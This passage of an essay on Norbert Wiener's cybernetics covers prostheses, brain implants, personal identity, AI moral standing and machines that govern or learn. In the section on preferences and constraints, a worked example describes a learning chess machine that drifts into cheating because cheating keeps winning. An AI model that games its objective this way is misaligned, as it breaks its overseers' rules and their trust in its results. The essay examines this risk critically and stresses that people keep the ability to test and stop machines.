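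Touch may still be useful as a supplement. Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Electro-haptic enhancement of speech-in-noise performance in cochlear implant users*, added vibration at the wrist while implant users listened to speech in noise. The vibration made no difference at first, but after a short period of training, the users identified 8.3 percentage points more words on average. That gain would help in a crowded room, although the users still got most of the speech information from the implant.

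### Lungs, hands and new powers

In the early 1950s, people paralysed by polio often depended on an iron lung, a chamber that breathed for them at its own rhythm. Wiener described a proposal to control the breathing motor with signals from the patient's weakened breathing muscles. The brain stem would still regulate the breathing, and the machine would supply only the strength. He hoped this would exercise the remaining muscles, so that some patients might eventually breathe without the machine.

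Although it was only a proposal, the idea was sound. In *Neural control of mechanical ventilation in respiratory failure*, Sinderby and colleagues (1999) used electrical signals from the patient's diaphragm to control a ventilator. Hospitals now use machines that work this way.

Wiener later applied the same reasoning to artificial hands. A person who loses a hand at the wrist keeps most of the muscles that moved the fingers, because they are in the forearm. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener explained how electrodes could pick up signals from these muscles to drive motors in an artificial hand. Learning to use it would be easier because the wearer would send the same nerve signals as before. Engineers in Russia had already built such hands, and some wearers had gone back to work. To restore touch, he suggested putting pressure gauges in the artificial fingers, connected to vibrators on the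 stump.

Wiener then extended the idea to parts "which we never have had". A ship's propeller serves as a dolphin's flukes, and an aeroplane combines an eagle's wings with radar for eyes. This gives some substance to his earlier, passing warning in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that machines for the disabled could also give dangerous new powers to "the already powerful". He did not explain how, but ships and aircraft with radar belong mostly to governments and large companies, and the engineering that restores a person's lost function can also increase the power of institutions.

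### The cyborg

The word *cyborg* came from *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), in which the engineer Manfred Clynes and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline proposed adapting the astronaut's body to space. They argued that carrying a bubble of Earth's air there was like a fish taking a little water with it onto land. They defined a cyborg as an organism with added parts that extend its unconscious self-regulation so that it can live in a new environment. An astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine".

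Their best example was a feedback loop for blood pressure, in which the error would control the release of a drug. Other proposals were far more ambitious. A device powered by solar or nuclear energy would recover oxygen from carbon dioxide, making breathing unnecessary. Cooling the body would reduce the ten pounds of food, water and oxygen a traveller uses each day.

Clynes and Kline showed something much simpler, a photograph of a rat with a small pump under its skin. The pump could slowly release a drug for 200 days, but it had no sensor and could not respond to the rat's condition. They wrote that such a pump could form a feedback loop if combined with sensing and control, so by their own definition the pump was only one component of a cyborg.

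They also acknowledged that the astronaut could not be left in charge of the regulation during a psychotic episode. The astronaut might deny being ill and refuse medicine, so they suggested that a crewmate or controllers on Earth should be able to trigger the injection. This would let other people alter the astronaut's mind remotely, through a system meant to free the astronaut.

Mills reports the historian Ronald Kline's view that cyborgs were marginal to early cybernetics, which focused mostly on analogies between people and machines. The hearing glove supports this view. It required training and constant attention, so its wearer would not have been a cyborg in the 1960 sense.

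People with type 1 diabetes who use automatic insulin pumps fit the definition much better. A sensor measures glucose, and a controller adjusts the insulin, including during sleep. Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested such a system in a trial of 168 patients. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with automatic control, a gain of more than two hours a day, and stayed at 59 per cent in the comparison group. Users still had to enter their meals into the system, so the regulation was not entirely unconscious.

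### Brain implants

Speech implants record patterns from the brain, which a computer is trained to turn into words. This is roughly the reverse of the hearing glove, which turns sound into patterns that a person must learn. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, placed 256 electrodes in the speech-related motor cortex of a 45-year-old man with motor neurone disease, whose speech few people could understand. On the first day, the system got 99.6 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 50. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, it later maintained 97.5 per cent accuracy over more than eight months, at about 32 words per minute, compared with roughly 150 in ordinary conversation.

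The result comes from only one man, but it is much stronger than the glove's. He used the system for more than 248 hours, much of it in his own conversations, with a vocabulary ten thousand times larger than the glove's. A language model did help the computer by favouring likely sequences of words.

Text on a screen does not let speakers hear themselves, which Wiener considered essential to good speech. Wairagkar and colleagues (2025), in *An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis*, worked with the same man and turned his brain activity directly into sound within about a fortieth of a second. He could sing simple tunes and change his intonation to ask a question. The synthesized speech was less accurate than the text. Listeners who wrote down what they heard got a little over half of the words right, compared with about 4 per cent for his unaided speech.

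In both studies the man was trying to speak aloud. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, asked four people with paralysis to imagine speaking instead. Decoding with a 125,000-word vocabulary was at best 74 per cent accurate. The researchers also detected traces of counting that they had not asked participants to say to themselves, so they tested a safeguard that kept the decoder off until the user thought of a particular phrase. The system recognised the phrase more than 98 per cent of the time. The study shows that an implant may pick up more than its user means to send, but not that anyone could read a stranger's thoughts, because the participants had electrodes in their brains and had helped to train the decoder.

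Movement implants have come close to Wiener's artificial hand, and results with them support his view that such a hand should feel as well as move. *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (Flesher et al., 2021) describes a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm by trying to move his own. When sensors in the robotic hand also stimulated the touch area of his brain, his median time for a grasping task fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

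*A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control in an individual with paralysis* (Willsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a man with paralysis who controlled virtual fingers and hit 76 targets a minute. He then used the same finger signals to fly a simulated drone, a modest example of Wiener's idea of prostheses for parts that humans never had.

Implants can also fail physically. The company Neuralink reported in May 2024 that some of the electrode threads in its first volunteer had pulled out of the brain in the weeks after surgery. Control got worse until engineers changed the software to make better use of the remaining signals.

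All of these trials involved too few people to show how an implant would work for a large and varied group of patients. They also connected machines to only a narrow part of the mind. The electrodes recorded from areas that prepare movement or stimulated an area that handles touch, and participants supplied the intentions themselves. None of the trials gave anyone a new memory or improved anyone's reasoning.

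### Neurons on chips

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan et al., 2022) describes an experiment that connected living neurons to the video game *Pong*. The researchers grew human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells according to the ball's position, and the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable stimulus after a hit and a random one after a miss.

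Within five minutes, the cultures were keeping the ball in play for longer than at the start, and cultures that received no feedback did not improve in this way. As in Ashby's homeostat, failure brought random disturbance and success brought stability. But the homeostat randomly changed its own settings, whereas here the experimenters disturbed the cells from outside and left them to reorganise themselves.

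The rallies stayed short, and a simple program can play *Pong* far better. The experiment matters because it shows that feedback can change the behaviour of real neurons outside a body. The word "sentience" in the title is harder to defend. Kagan and colleagues used it to mean responding adaptively to sensory input, but Balci and colleagues (2023) objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* that most people don't understand the word that way. The homeostat, which was made of magnets and switches, could also reasonably be called sentient under Kagan and colleagues' definition.

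## Wiener on what separates people from machines

Wiener would probably have avoided the word "sentience". He thought "life", "purpose" and "soul" were too vague for exact science, because people learn such words from familiar cases and have no rule for unfamiliar ones. Viruses multiply but lack much else that living things have, so biologists can stretch "life" to include them or narrow it to leave them out. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he compared people and machines by what they do. Both use information to hold off disorder, but people vary and learn far more, and Wiener concluded that using a person as a machine part is a degradation. His argument explains well what a fixed, repetitive job wastes, but it explains less well why people matter, and it leaves out almost everything about what such a job feels like to the person doing it.

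### Islands of order

Wiener used a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell to explain how information can hold off disorder. A container holds gas at an even temperature, though some molecules move faster than others. One tiny "demon" opens a door only for fast molecules, and a second opens another door only for slow ones. One end becomes hot and the other cold, and the temperature difference can drive an engine. The demons seem to reverse the rise of entropy using only information.

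Wiener's answer was that the demons have to see the molecules. In a sealed container, the light eventually reaches the same temperature as the gas and comes equally from all directions, which leaves the demons blind. They can go on sorting only if light keeps arriving from a hotter source. (Physicists have since traced the unavoidable cost to erasing the demons' records, but they agree that the demons can't win in a sealed container.)

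The Earth has such a source in the sun. Plants use sunlight to make starch from water and carbon dioxide, and animals live on what plants make. Machines can also create temporary order. For example, a lift uses information from a sensor to open its doors only when the car has arrived, which prevents people from falling down the shaft.

This likeness is real but very broad. Wiener admitted that if "life" meant anything that resists entropy, it would include many astronomical phenomena. Heims adds that physicists have since found that order arises more easily than Wiener supposed. Ilya Prigogine's group in Belgium showed that systems far from equilibrium can settle into complex patterns without a demon to sort them. For example, a thin layer of oil on a hot plate can form a honeycomb of circulating cells. Oil can form this pattern without learning, so resisting entropy can't be what makes people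 valuable.

Wiener expected the universe to end in "drab uniformity" and called us "shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet". He still hoped we could treat human life as all-important, which is a decision about values that physics neither requires nor forbids.

### Travelling by telegraph

The body replaces its matter over time, and experiments with tagged atoms had shown that every part of it does so faster than scientists had thought. According to Wiener, a person continues as a pattern, which the body maintains by negative feedback. For instance, the body holds its temperature near 98.6°F, and a change of ten degrees is almost always fatal. "We are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves", he wrote, and he compared a person to a whirlpool in a river and to a flame.

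Patterns can travel as messages. Wiener imagined an architect in Europe who supervises a building in the United States by sending drawings over a fast facsimile system and receiving daily photographs of the work. The architect takes part in the construction, although nothing physical crosses the Atlantic.

By the same reasoning, Wiener thought it conceivable to send a person by telegraph. An instrument would scan the body and brain, and a receiver elsewhere would rebuild them from local material. He thought the obstacles were enormous but only technical. The scanner would destroy tissue as it went, and slowing the body down enough to keep it stable would usually kill it. The message would also be very long. He estimated that the hereditary information in a single germ cell exceeds the contents of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

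The brain would add far more information to the message than the genes. The genes in a germ cell amount to about 6 billion units of information. Including just one unit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would make the message more than ten thousand times longer, and it would still leave out the thresholds.

As a precedent for such radical rebuilding, Wiener pointed to the butterfly, which remakes much of the caterpillar's body inside the pupa. This was an awkward choice, because two chapters earlier he had argued that little memory can survive metamorphosis, and he considered memory essential to individuality. In 2008, however, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that moths still avoided a smell they had learned to avoid as caterpillars, which suggests that some memory does survive. Even so, a pupa stays alive and in one place throughout, so the example tells us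 little about a person whom a machine has taken apart and rebuilt from other matter.

### One message, two receivers

Having the same pattern is not enough to make someone the same person, because a pattern can be telegraphed to more than one address. Suppose the same message goes to Paris and Rome, and each receiver builds a person with the traveller's body and memories. If having the same pattern were enough, the traveller would be both the person in Paris and the person in Rome. Those two would then have to be the same person as each other, which they can't be if one is asleep while the other is eating lunch.

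Wiener found "no inconsistency" in one individual forking into two who share a past and grow more and more different. Embryos already do this. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a frog embryo, each can grow into a whole frog, and human identical twins arise in a similar way. He thought minds might divide too, and mentioned a patient of the psychiatrist Morton Prince whose several personalities seemed to take turns and sometimes to coexist.

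This avoids the contradiction, but only by giving up the idea that a person has at most one future self. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he argued that identity matters less than the continuity of memory and character. Parfit also considered a case in which the scanner leaves the original alive but fatally damaged, and argued that dying while a copy lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in that position would probably not be comforted. Wiener's comparison with a flame doesn't help, because one candle can light another, leaving two flames.

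Copying people also threatens the value Wiener placed on individuals. He described the ant as a cheap, mass-produced article, worth no more than a paper plate. If a machine could print a person on demand, that person would be mass-produced too. Wiener did not discuss this, but he could have replied that copies diverge as soon as they learn anything new, so killing one would destroy something that no stored message contains. This reply is weaker just after the copying, when the copies have had little time to diverge.

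### What the ant lacks

Wiener based his contrast between people and ants on anatomy. An insect must shed its outer skeleton to grow, and in species with a pupa, few old memories can survive the rebuilding. Insects get their oxygen by diffusion through narrow tubes. Diffusion takes four times as long over twice the distance, so their bodies have to stay small. Their nerve cells are not much smaller than ours, so a small body holds far fewer of them. Since an adult ant must work properly from the start, nearly all of its instructions have to come from its wiring.

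Humans mature slowly. They can breed only after about a fifth of their lives, compared with a twelfth for mice, and people in the professions may spend 40 per cent of their lives learning. Wiener concluded that "variety and possibility" are part of the structure of the human body.

Wiener underrated insects. Karl von Frisch had shown decades earlier that honeybees can learn to connect a colour with food. Ants memorise routes, and many larger insects pump air by squeezing their abdomens. People learn vastly more than ants do, but this is a difference of degree.

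Wiener did not think learning separated people from machines either. He reported that Philips, in the Netherlands, had found a way for telephone equipment to record whom each customer called and give frequent calls better service. He counted this as learning because past results changed the equipment's general way of working. He also held that a machine with the same structure as a human body could have the same intellect.

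Someone with advanced dementia may be able to learn almost nothing. If human worth came only from learning, a good telephone exchange might deserve more consideration than that person, which nobody believes. Wiener presumably meant that learning is characteristic of the human species, but he did not explain why individuals who lack this ability still have human worth.

### People as cogs

Wiener thought a society that fixes everyone's role from birth copies the ant colony, and he called it a fascist state. He also had in mind Americans such as the businessman who surrounds himself with yes-men and the laboratory head who gives each subordinate one problem and resents any thought beyond it. He wrote that people whom an organisation uses as "cogs and levers and rods" are in effect parts of a machine, even though they are alive.

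Wiener condemned this for two reasons. It degrades human nature, and it wastes human abilities, since a person confined to one function "will not even be a good ant". The argument from waste is weaker than it looks. Assembly lines have produced many cheap cars with workers who repeated a few movements all day, and an owner may not care about abilities the factory doesn't need. The argument is strongest where tasks change often or where managers need to hear bad news from their workers. Elsewhere, the case against confining people this way depends on the claim that it degrades them.

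Engineers had built people into machines before cybernetics had a name. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014) retells a case from the historian David Mindell, in which the US Army asked the Sperry company for an anti-aircraft device that needed very little human help. Sperry's design needed nine operators, one for each variable in the calculation, and the men became known as "manual servomechanisms". The device relied on their judgement because even an unskilled operator could correct by eye for bad data that would cause errors in the machine, but each man had very little judgement to exercise.

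The comparison that led Wiener to condemn such jobs could lead someone else to design them. If a man and a motor can do the same task, an engineer may conclude that the army can treat the man as a motor. Wiener, who had modelled gunners as components during the war, concluded the opposite because he also believed that people ought to develop their potential. That belief does not come from cybernetics. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* cites projects in Chile and the Soviet Union whose designers were committed to forms of Marxism, and concludes that cybernetic systems come to reflect the beliefs of the organisations they serve. Heims warns that without Wiener's social philosophy, the rest of cybernetics can fit a "highly mechanical and dehumanizing" outlook.

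### The two editions

Wiener gave his social philosophy more prominence in the 1950 edition than in the 1954 edition. According to Heims, he wrote the first edition to explain what machines could do in fields that had seemed purely human, and to warn against "purely selfish exploitation" of these abilities. In the preface to the second, he gives a different subject, the effect of the American physicist Willard Gibbs on modern life.

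In Newton's physics, the whole past determines the whole future. Gibbs started from the fact that our knowledge of any system is limited, considered all the worlds that fit what we know, and worked out which outcomes are likely among them. Wiener went further and treated chance as a basic part of the universe itself. He compared it to St Augustine's idea of evil as incompleteness without malice.

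This physics supports the case for learning. In a world of chance, nobody knows which tasks people will have to do, so a society whose members cannot learn may fail at the first big change. Training each person from birth for a single task might work very well if we knew the future in detail.

But a society could also adapt if a few planners learned and the large majority did as they were told. That society would be wrong in how it treats the majority, and this wrong can't be explained in terms of probability. Wiener addressed it directly in the first edition, where he protested against one-way orders.

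The 1954 revision also removed much practical material. Heims reports that the original chapter on progress and entropy was much longer and covered American dependence on other countries for oil, copper and tin, the risk of an energy crisis, and synthetic foods that might contain traces of carcinogens. The 1950 ending credited communism with insisting on "the dignity and the rights of the worker", but the revised ending omits this remark.

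Wiener's protest is still present in the second edition, published in 1954. He keeps the passages about ants and cogs, and he names white supremacy as a reason the United States fell short of free communication. Someone who read only this edition would understand what he objected to but learn less about who was responsible.

### What the job feels like

Heims objects that cybernetics belittles subjective experience, treating sensations and feelings only as information that helps an organism survive. One of Wiener's own examples supports this objection. Wiener wrote that when he gives an order and gets a signal of compliance back, it is irrelevant to him whether the signal has passed through a machine or a person. The difference may be irrelevant to whoever gives the order, but it matters to the person who carries it out, who may be bored, frightened or in pain.

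Learning does not fully explain human worth in Wiener's account, and the capacity to feel could explain the rest. A person with dementia can suffer without learning anything, while a telephone exchange presumably feels nothing, however much it learns. The capacity to feel would also explain why a miserable job harms a worker even when it wastes no great talent.

In Wiener's defence, a theory of messages can leave feelings out without denying that they exist. But nothing in the theory connects feeling with worth, so his concern for people's happiness must come from outside it.

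### The independent self

Wiener took his principles of justice from the French Revolution. He defined liberty as each person's freedom to develop their human possibilities fully, equality as the principle that what is just between A and B stays just if they change places, and fraternity as good will towards all humanity. He added that the state should not restrict freedom more than necessary.

These principles seem to assume a separate individual whose freedom others should respect. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argued that Wiener tried to preserve this idea of the individual even though his science undermined it. Liberal thinkers had pictured a self that owns its body and acts on its own will, but cybernetics describes loops of information that run through both people and their surroundings, which makes it hard to say where a person ends.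 Bateson asked, for instance, whether a blind man's stick is part of the man. Hayles also rejected the idea behind Wiener's telegraph example, that a person is information that could exist apart from the body.

The charge is fair, but it weakens Wiener's picture of the self more than his ethics. A person can be harmed or silenced even if nobody can say exactly where that person ends, just as someone can blow out a flame that has no sharp edge. Control is a harder problem for Wiener. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* observes that he treated communication as a form of control and never reconciled this with his liberal convictions. If messages shape everyone all the time, he needs a way to tell persuasion from domination. His insistence on two-way communication helps because it lets people reply to those who give them orders, but it is only a partial answer, since a skilled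 swindler also listens carefully to the victim's replies.

Donna Haraway, a historian of science, welcomed the blurring that worried Wiener. Her *Manifesto for Cyborgs* (1985) defined the cyborg as "a hybrid of machine and organism" and argued for taking pleasure in confused boundaries, as well as responsibility for drawing them. Many arguments about women's proper place relied on a fixed idea of the natural body, and they lose their basis if the body has no fixed boundary. Haraway also saw a darker side to the cyborg. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* quotes her description of it as the "awful apocalyptic" endpoint of Western domination. Her approach has an advantage over Wiener's, because she can condemn the job of the "manual servomechanism" as domination without first proving that people are a special kind of thing. She still needs some account of who can be dominated,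 because otherwise her objection would apply to motors as well as people.

The philosopher Terrell Bynum reads Wiener more favourably in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. He regards Wiener as the founder of information ethics, the study of the moral problems that information technology raises. According to Bynum, Wiener thinks the purpose of a human life is to flourish by learning, reasoning and adapting, and Wiener's principles of justice describe the society that makes this possible. Bynum finds this view strikingly close to Aristotle's, though he knows of no evidence that Wiener based it on Aristotle.

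Bynum's account makes Wiener more systematic than he was. Bynum says Wiener derived his account of justice from human flourishing. But Wiener doubted that any higher authority than our own moral code could justify a conception of justice, and said he could only state what he and those around him thought necessary. Bynum himself finds many of Wiener's discussions "disappointingly sketchy".

The claim that Wiener founded computer ethics is easier to defend if it means that he was the first to work on it. Around 1950, he was asking how computers would affect health, work and democracy. Bynum compares Wiener's methods with those of later scholars such as Walter Maner, who took up computer ethics in the mid-1970s after noticing in his medical ethics classes that computers often made moral problems worse. Similar methods do not show that Maner learned them from Wiener.

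### The standing of AI systems

The current dispute over whether AI systems deserve moral consideration or legal rights involves the same disagreement about learning, bodies and experience, though this is not evidence that anyone took their position from Wiener. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or capable of robust agency, and that companies should prepare for it. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told an audience at the Vatican that machines are instruments and not persons (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He said that they have no experience and no body, do not go through joy and pain, and do not mature through relationships. He also warned that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human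 responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attended, fully endorsed the speech's main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

Wiener's criteria would make it hard to exclude AI systems, which learn in training and can respond in an enormous variety of ways. On the pattern view, it also shouldn't matter what a mind is made of. Wiener also thought that no individual mind has the absolute identity the Church's idea of the soul requires. Leo's criteria exclude machines only if he is right that they have no experience, which no list of abilities can confirm or refute. Leo's point about the body is easier to check, but the pattern view denies that it is relevant.

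Wiener's warning that people remain responsible for the choices they hand to machines does not depend on any of this. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. If such a robot owned little, its victims might get little compensation, and its makers might avoid paying.

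Leo XIV also warned that someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database may be reduced to a mere piece of data. Wiener's idea that a person is a pattern which a message could carry does not justify that reduction. On his theory, an official who treats a border file as the person leaves out nearly the whole pattern, because the file holds only a few facts, most of them out of date, and cannot learn or answer a question.

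## Wiener on who controls the machine

In the tenth chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener discussed a machine that might manage a whole society. He feared the people who would use it, but did not expect the machine itself to seize power. He extended this fear to armies and companies, which he also regarded as machines. But he ended the chapter by warning about machines that obey too literally and machines that learn, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the machine itself is no danger.

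### Two moves ahead

Wiener approached the subject through chess. A famous nineteenth-century chess machine, which Edgar Allan Poe wrote about, had been a fraud with a man hidden inside. Wiener proposed a real one. He thought it was easy to build a machine that played legally but badly, and hopeless to try to build one that played perfectly. But a machine could examine every possibility two moves ahead and choose the move that left it in the best position by some simple scoring method. This assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so a move that wins a pawn against a careless opponent but loses a rook against a careful one counts as losing a rook.

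Wiener stopped at two moves because the number of possibilities grows too quickly to look much further ahead. Suppose each player has about 30 legal moves per turn. One move by each side gives 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, two give 810,000 and three give 729 million. A machine that checked 10,000 positions a second would need 81 seconds to look two moves ahead but about 20 hours to look three moves ahead. For a whole game of fifty moves, the number of possibilities has 148 digits.

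Shannon had improved on this design. His scoring included control of the board and how well the pieces protected one another. His machine would also look further ahead when a position was unsettled, for instance when a king was in check. Wiener accepted Shannon's guess that it might play like a strong amateur or even a master, in a "stiff and rather uninteresting" style. The guess was too modest. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching much further ahead.

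### Preferences and constraints

Wiener thought a better machine would record every game it played and learn from the results. Its strength would then depend on its opponents. A wide variety of good players might produce a master, but badly chosen ones could ruin the machine, as bad riders ruin a horse. (In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level with no outside opponents, by playing against itself.)

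When a machine learns, it matters which parts of its behaviour learning can change. Wiener distinguished a *preference*, a tendency that still allows other behaviour, from a *constraint*, a feature that the builders have fixed permanently. He warned that if the rules of chess are not constraints, a learning machine may turn "without notice" into one that does something completely different.

Suppose a machine starts with a rating of 20 for legal play and 0 for cheating, such as taking the opponent's queen off the board. Each win with a method adds 1 to its rating, and each loss subtracts 1. The machine uses the method with the higher rating, but in every tenth game it tries the other one. Against equal opponents, legal play wins as often as it loses, so its rating stays near 20. Cheating wins every time if nobody stops it. After 210 games, the machine has cheated 21 times and cheating has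 a rating of 21. From then on, the machine cheats in nine games out of ten. A higher starting rating for legal play only delays the change, which comes after about 410 games if that rating is 40.

If the rules are a constraint, the program can choose only from a list of legal moves. It never cheats, so it never learns that cheating works, but it can still learn openings and tactics. AlphaZero's builders gave it the rules this way and left it to learn strategy.

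A constraint rules out only what somebody has thought of and can state exactly. The rules for moving chess pieces would not stop a machine from learning to play so slowly that its opponents give up. Players solved that problem by adding a clock, but nobody has a complete list of rules for running a country.

### The governing machine

Shannon suggested that a chess machine might be the first step towards one that evaluates military situations and finds the best move. Wiener warned readers not to dismiss this as idle talk, because von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematical theory of games had made a deep impression in Washington.

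The Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle went further in a review of *Cybernetics*, published in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, which Wiener quoted at length. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. It would collect information on things like production and the market, combine this with average human psychology, and calculate how a situation would probably develop. He suggested it might make up for the inadequacy of the human brain in politics.

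Dubarle argued that such a machine was possible in theory. He cited the anti-aircraft predictor as proof that machines could forecast, and chess machines as proof that they could find good decisions. He probably did not know that the predictor, which forecast only 20 seconds ahead, had done no better overall than straight-line extrapolation.

Dubarle thought that the machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game. The state would not need violence to make everyone else choose between immediate ruin and planned co-operation. A grain merchant, for example, could hardly resist a state that already knew the size of the harvest and what every other merchant intended to do.

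Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon. It would have to process an enormous amount of information quickly, and its forecasts would be unstable. He compared human affairs to a game with incomplete rules that change during play, depending on the situations the game produces and on how the players react to the results.

People may also react to the forecast. Suppose 600 of 1,000 drivers would normally take a bridge and the rest a tunnel, but for every 10 drivers over 500 forecast to take the bridge, 5 switch to the tunnel. If the forecast is 600, 50 drivers switch, so only 550 cross the bridge and the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 567 comes true because about 33 drivers switch. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that forecasters can in principle allow for the effect of publication in this way. But they have to know how strongly people will react, and that can change. If 8 drivers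 switch for every 10 instead of 5, the forecast of 567 is wrong by about 20.

Dubarle's example was the 1948 American presidential election, when the Gallup Poll predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. The election is mixed evidence for his argument. Some voters changed their minds after the pollsters had stopped asking, but the pollsters had also chosen their samples badly, which has nothing to do with changing rules.

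Dubarle thought the game could be stable under only two conditions. Either most players are ignorant and a skilled player exploits them, perhaps after finding a way to paralyse their minds, or people have enough good will to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. He feared a world state that would make Hobbes's Leviathan look like "a pleasant joke". He also advised the cybernetics teams to recruit some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher, although two anthropologists, Mead and Bateson, already took part in the Macy conferences.

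### Rule by people with machines

Wiener answered that the governing machine "is not frightening because of any danger that it may achieve autonomous control". He thought it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent, purposeful behaviour. The real danger, in his view, was that a person or group might use such machines, though "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also control people without the machines, through political techniques just as narrow and as indifferent to what people could become.

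Wiener thought people had been saved so far because the machine could not yet account for the vast range of things they might do. It could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another, which he described as the last stage of increasing entropy. This gives rulers a reason to make people more alike. A government that wanted better forecasts could collect more data, but it could also punish unusual behaviour or keep people ignorant, as in the first of Dubarle's two conditions.

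Wiener probably overestimated how uniform people would have to be, because a forecast can be useful to a ruler without being right about every individual. Insurers don't know which customers will crash, but they can still set premiums that cover the cost of the crashes. A police force that could guess where half of all protests would start could prevent many of them, even if the protesters were very different people.

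He also claimed that a sort of *machine à gouverner* was already in use on both sides of the Cold War. This was a mechanical technique for making policy, used by a "machine-like group of men", not a single device. American agencies were trying to apply the theory of games, which assumes that every player will follow the best available strategy. He suggested that the Russians had improved on it by allowing for players who get tired. He gave no document or example for this claim and wrote only that there was considerable evidence, "rather in deed than in words".

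### The Monkey's Paw and the djinnee

Wiener thought that Americans had plenty of know-how but very little of what he called *know-what*, the ability to decide what their purposes should be. His example was a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano. Within a week or two it was clear that the engineer was not particularly interested in the music and loved only the mechanism. Wiener thought this attitude was fine in a schoolboy, but he was less sure about it in people on whom a country's future depended.

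Wiener warned that a country without know-what will accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them. One of his illustrations was W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father uses a magic paw to wish for money. An agent of his son's employer arrives with exactly that sum, as compensation for the son's death in the machinery at work. (The sum is 200 pounds in the story, though Wiener remembered it as 100.) Wiener thought any decision-making machine that cannot learn would be as literal-minded as the paw. He said we should let such a machine decide our conduct only if we have first examined the laws of its action and know that we can accept its principles.

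Wiener's other illustration was the djinnee in the *Thousand and One Nights*, an angry spirit that a fisherman releases from a bottle. He wrote that a machine that can learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as we would have, or in a way we can accept. He left out the end of the tale, where the fisherman gets the djinnee back into the bottle by pretending not to believe it could have fitted inside.

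The two kinds of machine overlap, because a learning machine can also follow its goal too literally. The cheating chess machine learns from its results, but its only measure of success is winning. Constraints do not fully solve the problem, because a machine applies them as literally as any other instruction. Wiener returned to the problem in his 1960 article in *Science*.

These warnings also conflict with his reply to Dubarle. Wiener wrote that the danger to society comes not from the machine itself but "from what man makes of it". He called this the real point of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which machines that cannot act for themselves conquer humanity by using people as their organs. But if a learning machine reaches decisions that none of its owners wanted, it could be dangerous even when a democratic government uses it with excellent intentions.

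The two positions may be compatible if Wiener was writing about different machines. On this reading, the governing machine was helpless because the machines of 1950 were crude, and he thought the methods for building learning machines were still "very imperfect". His reassurance would then weaken as machines improved. He may also have been thinking mainly about responsibility. He held that people remain responsible for the decisions they give to a machine, and that anyone who tries to throw this responsibility away will find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind".

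That is a reasonable view of blame, but it leaves open how to prevent the harm. Limiting the power of the few people who might misuse a machine would address one danger. Even the best users would still need to test the machine and be able to stop it, because it might learn something they did not intend. A government could take either precaution and neglect the other.

### Machines of flesh and blood

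Wiener applied the same warnings to organisations. He counted government bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations as machines if they use people as parts. He argued that neither kind of machine will give us the right answers if we ask the wrong questions, and that "the Monkey's Paw of skin and bone" is just as deadly as one made of metal.

At the bank Wells Fargo, for example, managers set demanding targets for the number of accounts each customer should have. In 2016 US regulators fined the bank $185 million because employees, trying to meet the targets, had opened perhaps two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank got the additional accounts it had asked for, but probably no single person had wanted this result, so the blame is hard to assign, much as it might be with a computer.

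Organisations also differ from computers because their parts are people, who know what they are doing at least some of the time. A clerk can warn a manager that a target is absurd, and an engineer can refuse to help. Wiener didn't discuss this difference here.

### The 1947 letter

Wiener himself had refused to send his wartime paper to a researcher at an aircraft company, and he explained why in *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). Scholars customarily gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote, giving out scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain.

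Wiener opposed continuing wartime secrecy in peacetime. The wartime rules had restricted contact even between scientists on the same project, and he thought that keeping them would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but he refused to accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

Wiener argued that guided missiles could be used only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home. This was too sweeping, since by the mid-1950s the US Army was placing guided anti-aircraft missiles around American cities to shoot down bombers. His description fits long-range nuclear missiles much better.

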